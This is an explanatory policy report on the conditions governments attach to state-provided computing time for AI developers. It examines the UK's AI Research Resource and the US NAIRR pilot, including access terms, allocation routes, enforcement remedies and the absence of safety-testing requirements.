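# Conditions attached to state-provided compute for AI developers

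## What state-provided compute is and what can be asked in return

Public compute is computing time that a government owns, buys or pays for and then allocates to users. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, defines it similarly, as government-funded initiatives that give particular groups access to computing resources. Governments have provided public compute for decades. They bought many of the first supercomputers for weather forecasting, physics and defence, and turned to AI when training language models became too expensive for universities and small companies. The best-known programmes today are the UK's AI Research Resource, the National AI Research Resource pilot in the United States, and the EU's AI Factories, to which the EU plans to add far larger "gigafactories".

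People who receive state-provided compute usually accept conditions in exchange, meaning duties beyond what the law already requires of everyone. Many conditions are mild, such as a promise to publish results. A government could ask for much more, such as that a developer guard its model against theft or let official specialists test it for dangerous abilities before release.

The case for public compute began with the gap in computing power between companies and everyone else. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a market in which a few companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, own their computers, most other developers rent from cloud providers, and academics fall steadily behind. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) had proposed that governments give academics computing credits, buy computing time in bulk or build their own machines,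 partly so that people with no financial stake could check companies' claims about their systems. Governments have since added other aims, mainly economic growth and less dependence on foreign suppliers.

### Training runs, FLOP and GPU-hours

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training is the process of adjusting them. The computer takes a piece of text in small units called tokens, runs each token through the parameters to predict the next one, measures the error, and then works backwards to find how each parameter should change. The forward step costs about two arithmetic operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward step costs about twice as much. That makes six operations per parameter per token, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research group that tracks AI models, gives the resulting rule of thumb:

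training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Each operation is one FLOP. A hypothetical model of modest size, with 10 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, needs 6 × 10²² FLOP. Making the model ten times larger and training it on ten times as much text increases the compute needed a hundredfold, which is why computing time dominates the planning of a large training run.

Funders usually allocate compute in GPU-hours rather than FLOP. One GPU-hour is the use of one AI processor (a graphics processing unit, or GPU) for one hour. A training run's FLOP equal its GPU-hours, converted to seconds, multiplied by the chip's peak speed and by its utilisation, the share of that peak the run achieves. *Democratizing AI* (2025) gives an advertised peak of 989 trillion operations a second for Nvidia's GH200, the chip in the UK's most powerful public machine, and its measurements on several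 supercomputers show that users rarely reach advertised peaks. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30 to 50 per cent. At 40 per cent, one GH200-hour is about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so training the hypothetical model above would take about 42,000 GPU-hours, which is nearly five years on a single chip or under two days on a thousand.

The 40 per cent is a rough assumption. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38 to 43 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.1, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 per cent for a recent run at its steady pace and 18 per cent when the slow warm-up after restarts is included. That run used a newer chip with a peak more than twice as high, so each hour still yielded roughly as much useful arithmetic as an hour on a GH200 at 40 per cent. Older chips do less work per hour at the same utilisation. *EngGPT2* (2026), a language model's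 technical report, puts the model's whole training at about 250,000 GPU-hours and €500,000, mostly on Nvidia's A100, whose peak is less than a third of the GH200's. At equal utilisation, the same work would have taken about 79,000 GH200-hours.

A GPU-hour is a unit of time on a particular chip, so it is a poor measure of how big a trained model is. A funder who wants a testing duty to begin above a certain size of training run therefore has to set the threshold in FLOP or name the chip. The UK programme has offered allocations (the computing time awarded to one project) of up to 150,000 GPU-hours, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, whereas the largest commercial training runs have passed 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 70 million GH200-hours.

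### How a state provides compute

The simplest way for a state to provide compute is to buy the hardware, which a university or national laboratory usually runs. The operator opens each user's account, can see which jobs are running and can close the account. This arrangement gives the funder the most direct control over how the compute is used.

A state can also buy time on privately owned machines, as India does under its IndiaAI Mission. Unnamed officials quoted in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* said in October 2026 that the government would buy five years of GPU time from the winners of its latest bidding round, which was for 10,000 new chips. They said it would pass this time on to start-ups, researchers and others as they applied. The officials expected the advance purchase to help the operators attract investors. A buyer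 whose early commitment helps finance a facility is called an anchor customer. It can ask for something in return from the operator as well as the users, since the operator also needs the contract.

Under a third arrangement, users receive credits or vouchers to spend with a commercial cloud company. Some Chinese cities cut the price of computing for AI start-ups by 40 to 50 per cent this way, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024). Companies sometimes donate the credits. In October 2026, eleven technology companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing resources to the Genesis Mission, a US federal science programme. The pledges included up to $50 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. Donated computing time is a borderline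 case of public compute because the state does not pay for it. A donor can also set its own terms or stop giving.

Finally, a state can leave the computers to private companies and supply the land, grid connection and permits they need. The US Energy Department's offer of federal sites to data-centre builders is an example. Nobody receives an allocation of compute, so this is not strictly public compute, and any duty has to go into the lease or the power contract. It is included here because companies that can afford their own chips may still struggle to find somewhere to power them.

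Most programmes mix these forms. Davies and Vipra see a practical case for the mixture because private firms have the expertise, but they warn that it can reduce the state's control. They say that subsidies for commercial computing in particular leave public bodies with less say over both the infrastructure and what people build on it. This happens because a funder that works through a private operator has no contract with the user unless somebody creates one. The usual remedy, which lawyers call flow-down, is for the funder's contract to require the operator to include the same terms in its agreement with each user.

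### What a funder can ask for

Conditions differ first in what they are for. The examples in the table are invented.

| Purpose | What the recipient might agree to |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | Set up a research team in the funding country before applying |
| Permitted use | Run only the project described in the application |
| Openness | Publish the results, the code or the trained model |
| Security | Protect the model's parameters against theft and control who can log in |
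| Safety testing | Let an outside body examine the model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards |
| Economic return | Pay a royalty, give the state shares, or keep production in the country |

Eligibility rules are hard to classify because some of them also work as conditions. *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities* (Mazzucato and Rodrik, 2023), a study of the terms that governments attach to support for firms, separates rules that only sort applicants from rules that change what applicants do. A limit on company size only sorts, since nobody expects a firm to shrink to qualify. A rule that pushes a firm to adopt cleaner technology so that it can apply works as a condition, even if it is labelled an eligibility rule. The same test applies to compute. Requiring applicants to be registered in the country mostly sorts them, while requiring a written security plan may well make a start-up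 write one.

Mazzucato and Rodrik also do not count the activity that the support directly pays for as a condition. For example, they would not say an export subsidy has a condition just because it raises exports, but they would if the government also asked the exporter to train its workers. By this reasoning, a promise to use free GPU-hours for training a model is hardly a condition, but a promise to have the model tested is one, because testing takes up the developer's time and might delay a launch.

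Davies and Vipra drew on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts in Canada, the EU, India, the UK and the United States. The conditions they found most often were open publication and particular licences, while profit-sharing was rare. They also list "development practices and safety requirements" among common conditions, but safety testing itself was still mostly a proposal in early 2025. They recommend it as something facilities "could" add with help from regulators and standards bodies.

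*Democratising AI* (2023) offers one argument for adding a testing duty. Limits on computing power can keep people who would misuse dangerous models from getting them, so governments should weigh the risks and benefits before providing large amounts of compute. The argument is strongest for large allocations, since a testing duty would only add paperwork for a student with a few hundred GPU-hours.

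### When the duty falls

Timing matters as much as purpose, because the funder's position weakens as the user consumes the allocation.

Some conditions must be met before a developer gets access. Suppose a start-up applies for 50,000 GPU-hours to train a model that designs proteins. The funder will not open the account until the company has shown who can log in and submitted a plan for screening for dangerous designs. If the plan is poor, the funder refuses access before any compute has been used.

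Some conditions apply while the compute is being used. Under staged release, the operator provides the compute in parts and checks the usage records before releasing each one. For example, a university laboratory might receive 100,000 GPU-hours in four equal parts, to be used only for a model that reads medical scans. Staged release depends on the operator being able to tell what a job is for. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists how to ensure that researchers use compute for its stated purpose as an unsolved problem.

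Some conditions apply only after the compute has been used. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on a public machine, having agreed to give a government testing body four weeks with the finished model before release. By the time it must provide that access, the company has used its GPU-hours and holds the model, and the state cannot take the computing time back.

Safety testing mostly belongs in this last group. A funder can require a testing plan at the start, and testers can examine a half-trained model, but nobody can test the final version before it exists. The condition a safety-minded government would want most therefore tends to fall due when the government has the least compute left to withhold.

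### Conditions and regulations

A condition on state-provided compute binds only the developers who accept the compute, while a regulation binds every developer it covers, including those who want nothing from the state. If a country's law requires tests before release, a company that trains on its own chips must comply. If the requirement appears only in the terms of a public supercomputer, the company can lawfully avoid it by not using that machine. Conditions and regulations can be hard to tell apart when they contain the same requirement. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists registration requirements for large language models among China's conditions of access, but where the law already requires every developer to register, the access terms add no new duty.

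*Federal Funding Conditions*, a Congressional Research Service legal guide for members of Congress, explains that the US Supreme Court treats a funding condition much like a contract, which the recipient must accept "knowingly and voluntarily". In *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections and Public Safety* (2026), a prisoner sought damages from two prison officials personally, under a religious-freedom statute that applies to prisons with federal funding. He lost because the officials had not personally agreed to the conditions their employer accepted with the money. The same reasoning applies fairly directly to AI models. A university that accepts a testing duty is bound by it, but a company that later downloads the university's published model and retrains it has made no promise to the funder, unless the model's licence imposes the same duty.

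The government has plenty of room to set conditions within the contract. Congress has used highway money to get states to raise the drinking age to 21, and the Supreme Court allowed it. The Congressional Research Service describes four limits: the terms must be clear in advance, they must relate to the purpose of the programme, they must not coerce, and they must not require a violation of another part of the Constitution. The limit on coercion mainly protects states, and some lower courts have doubted whether it protects private recipients at all. For compute, the requirement that terms relate to the programme's purpose probably matters more. Requiring a company to test the model it trained on the public machine seems easy to justify, but requiring it to submit every other model it makes would invite a legal challenge. An agency also needs authority from Congress to add its own terms.

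### Three questions for every programme

The terms that a user signs set out what the programme requires, which may be less than its announcement suggests. A request that the recipient "act responsibly" is too vague to check. Mazzucato and Rodrik look for measurable criteria and a plan for monitoring them, but they also warn that a long list of conditions can stifle the work being funded. They prefer a clear goal that leaves the method open.

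Whether a developer needs the compute enough to agree to conditions depends on its outside option, meaning what it would do for compute if it refused. A doctoral student may have no other source. A frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached, normally has its own chips or a contract with a cloud provider. Leverage is the extent to which offering or withholding compute changes what a developer does. A signature alone does not prove leverage, because a company that already planned to test its model gives up nothing when it promises to. Mazzucato and Rodrik treat the same problem as one of cause and effect, asking whether the firm did something it would not have done otherwise.

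US agencies may end an award when the recipient fails to comply with its terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Litigation Over the Trump Administration's Grant Terminations* (2026). Where the law allows, they may also end an award that no longer serves the agency's priorities, so a recipient that complies fully can still lose its support. Ending an award penalizes the recipient only while there are GPU-hours left to cancel. After that, a funder needs another remedy, such as clawback, which is a right to recover money or value, or debarment, which shuts the recipient out of future awards. Venugopalan, a former practitioner-in-residence at Harvard's Kennedy School, reads Mazzucato and Rodrik's case studies as showing that conditions work when they are clear, when someone can monitor them and when the government enforces them. In those cases, from industries such as construction,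 vaccines and semiconductors, the state could often withhold a payment or a loan write-off until the firm had delivered, whereas a funder of compute has usually provided all of its support before the recipient delivers.

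## United Kingdom: the AI Research Resource

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists of two supercomputers that English universities run with government money. The University of Bristol operates the larger one, Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 of Nvidia's GH200 chips. The University of Cambridge hosts the other, Zenith. It replaced an older machine called Dawn in October 2026, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public funder of research. The government expects to have invested about £350 million in the programme's machines by 2030. It requires every project to take place in the UK and to aim at some benefit there.

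The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, the university team that runs Isambard-AI, says on its help page *Applying for Access* that outside bodies allocate time on the machine and that the team is not allowed to extend those allocations. UKRI is the main allocator. It also has discretion over use and priorities under the access principles in *DRI Cybersecurity Workshop* (2024), a set of slides from STFC, UKRI's council for large research facilities. A user therefore has two agreements, one with the university and one with UKRI. Bristol publishes its terms online, while UKRI puts its own in an offer letter to each successful applicant.

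### What Isambard-AI users agree to

According to the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Access Terms and Policies*, new users must accept the University of Bristol's terms when they first log in, and the university records the date in case of a dispute. Accepting also commits the user's employer, because under the university's *Access Terms* the contract is between the university and the institution or company the user works for.

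Users may run only the project they described when they applied. Any activity outside the award counts as misuse under the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Acceptable Use Policy*, so a company awarded compute time to train a protein model could not switch to training a chatbot, even a harmless one.

They also undertake to "disseminate the useful results" of their research to the public and to others who could benefit. A separate clause on subsidies commits them to making all results freely available. Read literally, "all results" would include a trained model, but neither clause mentions models or sets a deadline. It is unclear whether a team that publishes a paper but keeps the model to itself has complied.

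The terms ban commercial use outright and also include a promise that research will not be for "private or commercial consumption or gain". This is the hardest part of the contract to interpret, because several AIRR routes exist specifically for companies.

The clause on AI law requires users to comply, "where relevant", with the EU AI Act and any UK laws on artificial intelligence. Most of this adds nothing to existing law, and "where relevant" presumably exempts users whom the EU Act would not otherwise cover. But users also agree to run AI in line with "any governmental guidance", which people are normally free to ignore. If ministers published guidance asking developers to submit certain models for testing, Bristol could argue that its users had already agreed to follow it. A court might well find the phrase too vague to enforce, but no other term comes as close to imposing a testing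 duty.

The security terms are more specific. Users must comply with UK and US export controls and with the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which allows ministers to review acquisitions in sensitive sectors. Users are responsible for their project's output and for everyone they give access to. They may send and receive data only from locations listed in a due-diligence assessment and approved by Bristol or UKRI. These rules mostly cover access to the machine and the movement of data, and the only protection against theft of a trained model is a general duty to secure accounts and material appropriately.

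Users must also give Bristol information about their "Material" when the university reasonably requests it to verify compliance, or when the university has to provide it to UKRI or a public authority. Material covers whatever the user puts on the machine and any results, which seems to include a trained model. Officials could therefore learn a good deal about what someone had built. But this duty does not require users to hand over a model for testing, and the terms set no safety standard for judging the information they supply.

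If Bristol or UKRI thinks a user is breaking the terms, the university may suspend access. It may stop a running program to protect the system or other people's work. It may close the account after a material breach, or if the user poses a security risk to the system or a third party. For minor breaches, the centre may simply tell the project leader or the funder. The university can sue for its losses, including damage to its reputation, but the terms contain no right to recover the value of the GPU-hours. The university acquires no rights over what users make.

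In April 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what contract terms, monitoring or audits stop AIRR users from training models in breach of copyright. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, pointed to the access agreements and said a breach could lead to investigation, suspension, termination or the withdrawal of allocations. She did not name any particular monitoring or audit arrangement in her answer, which Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces from the official record. The remedies she listed require evidence or reasonable suspicion, so they depend on someone noticing a problem first.

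### The grant behind the terms

Many of these clauses come from Bristol's funders. The Treasury provided the money, UKRI granted it to Bristol with conditions, and Bristol passes some of those conditions on to users. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, an excerpt from the grant, makes Bristol and UKRI responsible for ensuring that users undertake to disseminate useful results and avoid research for private gain. The access terms repeat that wording almost exactly. A catch-all clause also forbids users from doing anything that would put Bristol in breach of the grant.

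Some of the grant's duties apply only to the University of Bristol, not to the computer's users. UKRI can ask for information on outputs, outcomes and impacts for up to seven years after the grant ends. The grant runs to December 2029, according to the university's *Schedule 4*, so reporting could continue until the end of 2036. However, this duty concerns "the Project", which the grant defines as buying and running the computer and managing access to it, expressly excluding the users' own research. A start-up that trains a model in 2026 therefore does not have to report to UKRI under this clause, though Bristol may need some information from the start-up to write its own reports.

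The same definition of "the Project" limits the ethics clause to the running of the supercomputer. Under that clause, UKRI and Bristol must bring ethical issues to the relevant approval or regulatory body, and work that needs approval may not begin without it. If "the Project" included the models that users train, UKRI could fit a safety review into this approval process.

AI safety research is one of the machine's purposes under the grant. The access principles list it, and the project description includes research that "informs frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety", alongside general research by universities, non-profit organisations and public bodies. This gives UKRI good grounds for awarding time to safety researchers, but it does not oblige other users, such as a team working on nuclear fusion, to do any safety work. If UKRI ever added a testing condition, it might be easier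 to defend because it would serve an existing purpose of the grant.

Bristol could add a new condition through a simple procedure. It can change its terms whenever it reasonably and in good faith thinks a change is needed, and users must accept the new version before they can continue. In April 2026 the grant excerpt and the project description were schedules to the access terms, but by August the menu beside the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *End User License Terms* listed only the schedules on data processing and software licences. The two missing schedules may no longer be part of the contract.

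### The routes and their sizes

Developers can apply for AIRR time through several routes, some permanently open and others with a single deadline.

| Route | Who can apply | Compute per project |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | UK businesses of any size, charities, research organisations | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months |
| Rapid Access | UK micro, small and medium-sized businesses | 20,000 GPU-hours over three months |
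| Innovator (closed January 2026) | As for Gateway | 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours over six months |
| AI for Science call (closed December 2025) | Universities, public research bodies, charities, UK businesses | 200,000 to 1 million GPU-hours |
| AI open access call (closed July 2026) | Academia, industry, the public sector and others in the UK | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours over six or twelve months |
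| Sovereign AI | Start-ups doing AI research in the UK | Up to 1 million GPU-hours |
| Cloud access call (closed July 2026) | UK small and medium-sized businesses | Up to £400,000 in cloud credits |

The small routes involve very little scrutiny. UKRI's guidance for Gateway (2025) describes a "light touch" review in which an official checks that the project is in scope, that AIRR would add value and that nobody has raised concerns about the compliance information. Rapid Access applicants face the same questions. UKRI used to allow up to two months between a Rapid Access application and the start of access, but now aims for no more than two weeks. A serious safety review would be hard to fit into that time. It would also be disproportionate for most of these projects, because 20,000 GPU-hours is only about half of what is needed to train a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens.

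Applicants for larger allocations have to address ethical issues. In the Innovator round, assessors scored whether applicants had identified and evaluated the ethical or responsible-research issues and explained how to manage them (UKRI, 2025). The UK Government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025), the call for scientific projects, had a similar criterion. So did its *AI open access call* (2026), which offered 8 million GPU-hours and took over part of Innovator's scope. An applicant with a careless plan could lose marks and miss out on an allocation. But the guidance for these calls describes no later check on whether successful applicants followed their plans, so the criterion mainly helps to select applicants.

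Innovator also provides a working example of staged release. UKRI expected applicants to have used a smaller award first. If they had not, the first month of the new award became an assessment period, and UKRI held back the full allocation until the team had shown that its work was feasible and could scale up. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* gives the use of at least 10,000 GPU-hours as an example of such proof. The check is purely technical, so a team could pass it with a badly secured or dangerous model. But UKRI already has the administrative process to release part of an award, carry out a check and then release the rest.

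Successful applicants must also complete an equality monitoring form before they receive the link to their project. The funder could require a security plan in the same way.

Companies must also pay part of the cost of their projects. To comply with the Subsidy Control Act 2022, UKRI caps the share of a project's eligible costs that free compute may cover. For experimental development, the stage closest to a product, the cap is 45 per cent for a small company, 35 per cent for a medium-sized one and 25 per cent for a large one. A small company that receives compute worth £450,000 for such a project must therefore have eligible costs of at least £1 million and cover the rest, at least £550,000, itself. Gateway and Innovator were open to businesses of any size, so even a frontier developer with a British subsidiary could in principle have applied, but an allocation of 150,000 GPU-hours would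 hardly have been large enough to justify the application.

### Companies and the ban on commercial use

Rapid Access is meant to support "early-stage development of AI products prior to market launch", according to UKRI guidance (2025). But the machine's terms forbid any commercial use, so it is unclear how a company can use it to develop a product.

The terms most likely distinguish developing a product from selling it. Bristol's project description defines research broadly enough to include experimental development, and the company routes cover only feasibility studies, industrial research and experimental development. On this reading, a start-up may build and refine a model on Isambard-AI but may not run it there for paying customers. This is consistent with the flat ban but is harder to reconcile with the promise that research will not be for "private or commercial consumption or gain",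 since a start-up develops a product because it hopes to gain from it.

UKRI's offer letter may resolve the conflict. It contains the award's terms and any notice required by subsidy law, and a company accepts those terms by logging in and using the compute. The public guidance does not reproduce the terms, so outsiders can read the contract that seems to forbid commercial work but not the one under which companies receive their awards, and they cannot tell how much of what it makes a company has to share.

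### Sovereign AI and the option to invest

The largest allocations for start-ups come through Sovereign AI, a £500 million government unit that works much like a venture capital fund. At first, the UK Government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) invited applications only from universities and public research organisations. In April 2026 the unit announced its first compute awards to companies, of up to 1 million GPU-hours each. The six recipients were Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey, according to the UK Government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*.

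According to the same announcement, Sovereign AI agreed a right of first refusal on future investment with "a number of the recipients" in return for the compute, though evidently not with all six. Such a right ordinarily requires a company that is raising money to give the holder the chance to invest before it turns to others. The government describes the purpose as "ensuring the public captures value" from national resources. The announcement does not specify which companies agreed, how long the rights last or how the parties would set a price.

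This condition is meant to give the state an economic return, and it is fairly mild. In exchange for compute, the state gets only the right to buy shares, and a company that never raises more money gives up nothing. The main drawback for the company is that other investors may hesitate to spend time on a deal that the government could take from them. The right gives officials no say over how a company tests or releases its models. But the arrangement shows that the government can negotiate terms with individual AI companies in exchange for GPU-hours, and that some companies will accept them. The government could use the same method to negotiate other kinds of conditions.

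The published selection criteria do not mention safety. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists strategic relevance to the UK, a pathway to scale, technical quality and a real need for compute. It includes "trust & assurance" among the fields it wants to support, but companies in other fields do not have to demonstrate either. The start-up offer's written criteria are therefore less demanding than those of the scientific calls of similar size, which included ethics. Some of the work is in sensitive areas. Cosine builds coding agents for defence and national security customers, and Twig Bio is training a model to design strains for biomanufacturing, where a government might reasonably want to check for misuse.

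Companies that receive compute undergo due diligence, and Sovereign AI expects them to obey the law, including copyright law. Baroness Lloyd repeated this when a peer asked whether officials assess a company's compliance with copyright before making an award (Parallel Parliament, *Sovereign AI Fund*, 2026). She did not say that anyone examines how a company trained its models.

Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that the offer to start-ups drew over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours in its first three months. Isambard-AI could supply about 48 million GPU-hours in a year if every chip ran without a break, so meeting these requests would take the entire machine about 17 months. The government responded by doubling the amount set aside for start-ups. With so many applicants, it could insist on a reasonable condition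 even if an applicant withdrew over it. It does not have this leverage over the largest developers, because a million GPU-hours would provide less than 2 per cent of the compute for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Cloud credits

In July 2026 the government tried a different way of providing compute. The UK Government's *Cloud access call* (2026) offered small and medium-sized companies credits of up to £400,000 per project to spend with approved commercial providers. Applications were open for a week, and the government planned to choose about 20 projects, so the credits would cost at most around £8 million.

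Assessors scored each application on its benefit to the UK's strategic position, its chance of a meaningful breakthrough, the difference public support would make, and the team's ability to deliver. The last criterion included the ability to deliver the project "safely", a term that was not explained. If too many companies applied, officials would filter them by national benefit and deliverability, then hold a ballot.

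The strictest term concerns security. Every user must follow the system's operating procedures, and according to the call, failure to do so can lead to civil and criminal liability, "up to and including imprisonment". The terms on evaluation are much looser. The government expects applicants, including unsuccessful ones, to answer surveys and give interviews about their progress and their experience of the service, but they may withdraw at any point. The government uses this evidence to assess whether the pilot was worth the money, and the evaluation does not involve testing anyone's model.

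### Model testing and the AI Security Institute

No AIRR route has a published requirement that developers submit their models to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. The route guidance and the Isambard-AI terms also do not require testing for dangerous capabilities by anyone else. An individual offer letter or Cambridge's agreement for Zenith could contain such a requirement. This seems unlikely, because applicants would need to allow time and staff for testing, and UKRI would have good reason to warn them in the guidance. The closest provision in the Sovereign AI announcement is "independent product validation", which the government offers to start-ups as support.

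UK AISI also benefits from the programme as a user. The access principles for Isambard-AI list it, as the "Frontier Model Taskforce", among the public bodies for which the machine provides compute. According to a note in the grant, this taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute, as UK AISI was then called. The principles do not reserve a fixed share of compute for it, but they specify that none of its use may lead to commercial outcomes, which keeps it from competing with the companies it tests.

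Giving compute to the tester avoids most of the difficulties of putting a condition on the developer. It requires no signed agreement, and the work can cover models that companies trained on their own chips. With enough GPU-hours, UK AISI can run a published model through thousands of trials, or retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. UKRI can support the same kind of research in universities through its ordinary funding calls. However much public compute it has, though, UK AISI still needs a company's permission to examine a private model.

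In the Innovator and open access calls, UKRI and its partner department also reserved the right to pause users' access for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements". An urgent evaluation of a dangerous model could plausibly qualify, in which case the government could free part of Isambard-AI for it without waiting for the next round of awards.

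## United States: the NAIRR pilot

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) connects American researchers and teachers with computers, models and data that universities, federal agencies and companies already have. It has no supercomputer of its own. A congressionally appointed task force proposed NAIRR, according to the Computing Research Association's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025). The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot in January 2024. Fourteen other federal agencies and 28 private partners joined it, and the partners contribute their resources without charge, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025).

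The pilot began under an executive order from President Biden and continued after President Trump revoked the order, an NSF spokesman told FedScoop. It was due to end in January 2026, but NSF is now making it permanent, according to GovExec's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026). In September 2026 NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. By then the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators, according to *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). The grant pays for coordination, a website and user support. NSF's call for bids ruled out spending it on computers for researchers, so any growth in compute has to come from other federal budgets or from donors.

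The federally supported machines are modest. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a slide deck by Michael and Middelkoop (2025), lists five systems with a total of about 1,360 Nvidia H100 or related Grace Hopper chips. That is a quarter of the number in Isambard-AI, and NAIRR has to share them with other programmes. According to FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*, NSF official Ellen Zegura expected the agency to be "priced out" of the very highest-end computing and wanted it to provide the next level down.

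### Who can apply and how NAIRR chooses

The pilot is open to US universities, non-profit organisations, government bodies, and start-ups and small businesses that hold federal grants, according to *NAIRR Program*, a copy of the call hosted by Argonne National Laboratory's computing facility (ALCF). Other companies may qualify for particular resources. A frontier developer would not normally be eligible and would have little reason to apply.

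Applicants write up to three pages on their scientific goal, the compute they need, the support they want and the team's experience. At least two reviewers assess whether each proposal fits the programme's focus areas, whether the team is ready and experienced, whether the method is feasible, and whether the request is necessary and well calculated. The criteria do not cover ethics or misuse, whereas the UK's larger calls gave applicants marks for identifying ethical issues. A NAIRR reviewer who noticed that a project was dangerous could presumably object, but applicants do not have to discuss such dangers in their proposals.

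Approved proposals then go to a matching committee, which includes a representative of every organisation that provides resources. The committee decides which machine or service each project will use and may change the amount. Applicants hear the outcome within three months. Small trials of up to three months on one resource can use a quicker route, which requires only an online form. Applicants may add a one-page document.

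Michael and Middelkoop give two examples of excellent requests from very different projects. One team asked for 50,000 GPU-hours on a machine with Nvidia's A100 chips, plus 25,000 hours on another kind of AI processor, to train and test models. The GPU-hours are equivalent to about 16,000 GH200-hours at equal utilisation, less than a Rapid Access award in the UK. The other team asked for $16,000 worth of access to OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer questions from visitors to a public data website. A condition that recipients have "their model" tested would be meaningless for this second team, because it would be using OpenAI's model rather than training its own.

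Safety was at first a prominent research subject in the pilot. The first call for proposals, which closed on 1 March 2024 according to Dillon (2024), gave priority to "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI". Its examples included testing AI systems, protecting models against attack and ensuring that they obey "safety guarantees". The next call, in May 2024, listed AI safety alongside subjects such as cancer treatment and farming. By September 2025 the focus areas included "interpretability, security and trust" but no longer used the word "safety". As in the UK, making safety a research priority put no duty on other users.

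### What users agree to

Everyone on a project must work through an eligible organisation that is physically in the United States, although most resources do not require US citizenship. The pilot publishes each project leader's name and affiliation, along with the project's title, abstract and resources, so outsiders can see who received compute for a project that sounds risky. Users normally have 12 months to finish their projects.

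The most demanding condition is openness. The first call, in 2024, required all project "results" to be open and publishable. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) gives the current rule, that "research products must be made openly available". A trained model is more obviously a product than a result, so the newer wording probably covers it. Columbia University's guidance for its own researchers, CUIT's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, is softer, with teams making all products public "to the extent possible".

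That qualification could matter a great deal for a dangerous model. Suppose a university team trains a model on virus data and finds it better than expected at suggesting harmful changes. The openness rule pushes the team to publish the model. The team might argue that safe publication is not possible, but the guidance leaves unclear whether "possible" covers risks to the public or only obstacles such as privacy law and someone else's copyright. For most projects, openness probably helps safety a little because anyone can examine the model. It is a poor rule for the rare project where the model itself is dangerous, because nobody can withdraw the parameters once other people have copied them.

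Project leaders also submit two or three paragraphs on their progress after one month and again after six, and a three-page report at the end. These reports currently cover progress and do not involve giving anyone access to the model. NAIRR could easily add a question about safety to them.

Some of the federal machines also belong to ACCESS, an NSF programme that allocates time on university supercomputers. Researchers who use ACCESS accounts or services must accept its acceptable-use policy when they register and again every 12 months. The version that ACCESS (2025) issued in December reserves allocations for "open research intended for publication" and for education and training. Users may do only work consistent with their approved project and may not use the resources for financial gain. They must also follow the policies of whichever centre runs the machine.

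Because NAIRR accepts some start-ups, the ban on financial gain raises the same difficulty as Bristol's ban on commercial use. In its first call, NAIRR told applicants who expected to produce commercially valuable intellectual property to approach providers that could accommodate it. In effect, each provider decides how much commercial work to allow.

The security rules in the ACCESS policy protect the machines. Users must keep passwords private, report suspected breaches immediately and obey export controls. Project leaders must vet everyone they add and confirm that none of them is subject to a federal research-security ban. Users may not share their accounts with other people or with automated processes they did not start themselves, which seems to allow an AI agent that the user launched. The policy has no rule about protecting trained models from theft, though a model that must be published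 would have little need for one.

ACCESS can suspend or end a user's access, as can the project leader and the centre that runs the machine. ACCESS also reports illegal activity to the authorities. Like Bristol's terms, the policy does not require rule-breakers to repay the value of the compute they have used.

The published terms of the pilot and ACCESS do not require users to test finished models for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards, or to let the government do so.

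### Companies as donors

The best-known AI companies in NAIRR are donors, whereas companies in the UK programme are mostly applicants. Michael and Middelkoop list Microsoft and IBM among the providers of cloud computing, and OpenAI and Anthropic among those providing model access. A government that wanted to influence frontier developers through NAIRR would therefore be making demands of companies that donate to the programme.

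Donors can also stop contributing. Nvidia's cloud service, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud were all listed as "on pause" in September 2025 and again in January 2026. The slides do not give a reason. Researchers could not count on those services, and NSF had no payment to withhold.

The donors set some of the terms too. Eligibility rules differ by resource, and under the ACCESS policy users accept the terms of any third-party application they reach through ACCESS. In the pilot's "Deep Partnerships", a company works closely with selected researchers, and the subject areas, deadlines and expectations vary by partner. A user of donated services may therefore have agreed to several companies' rules that NSF did not write.

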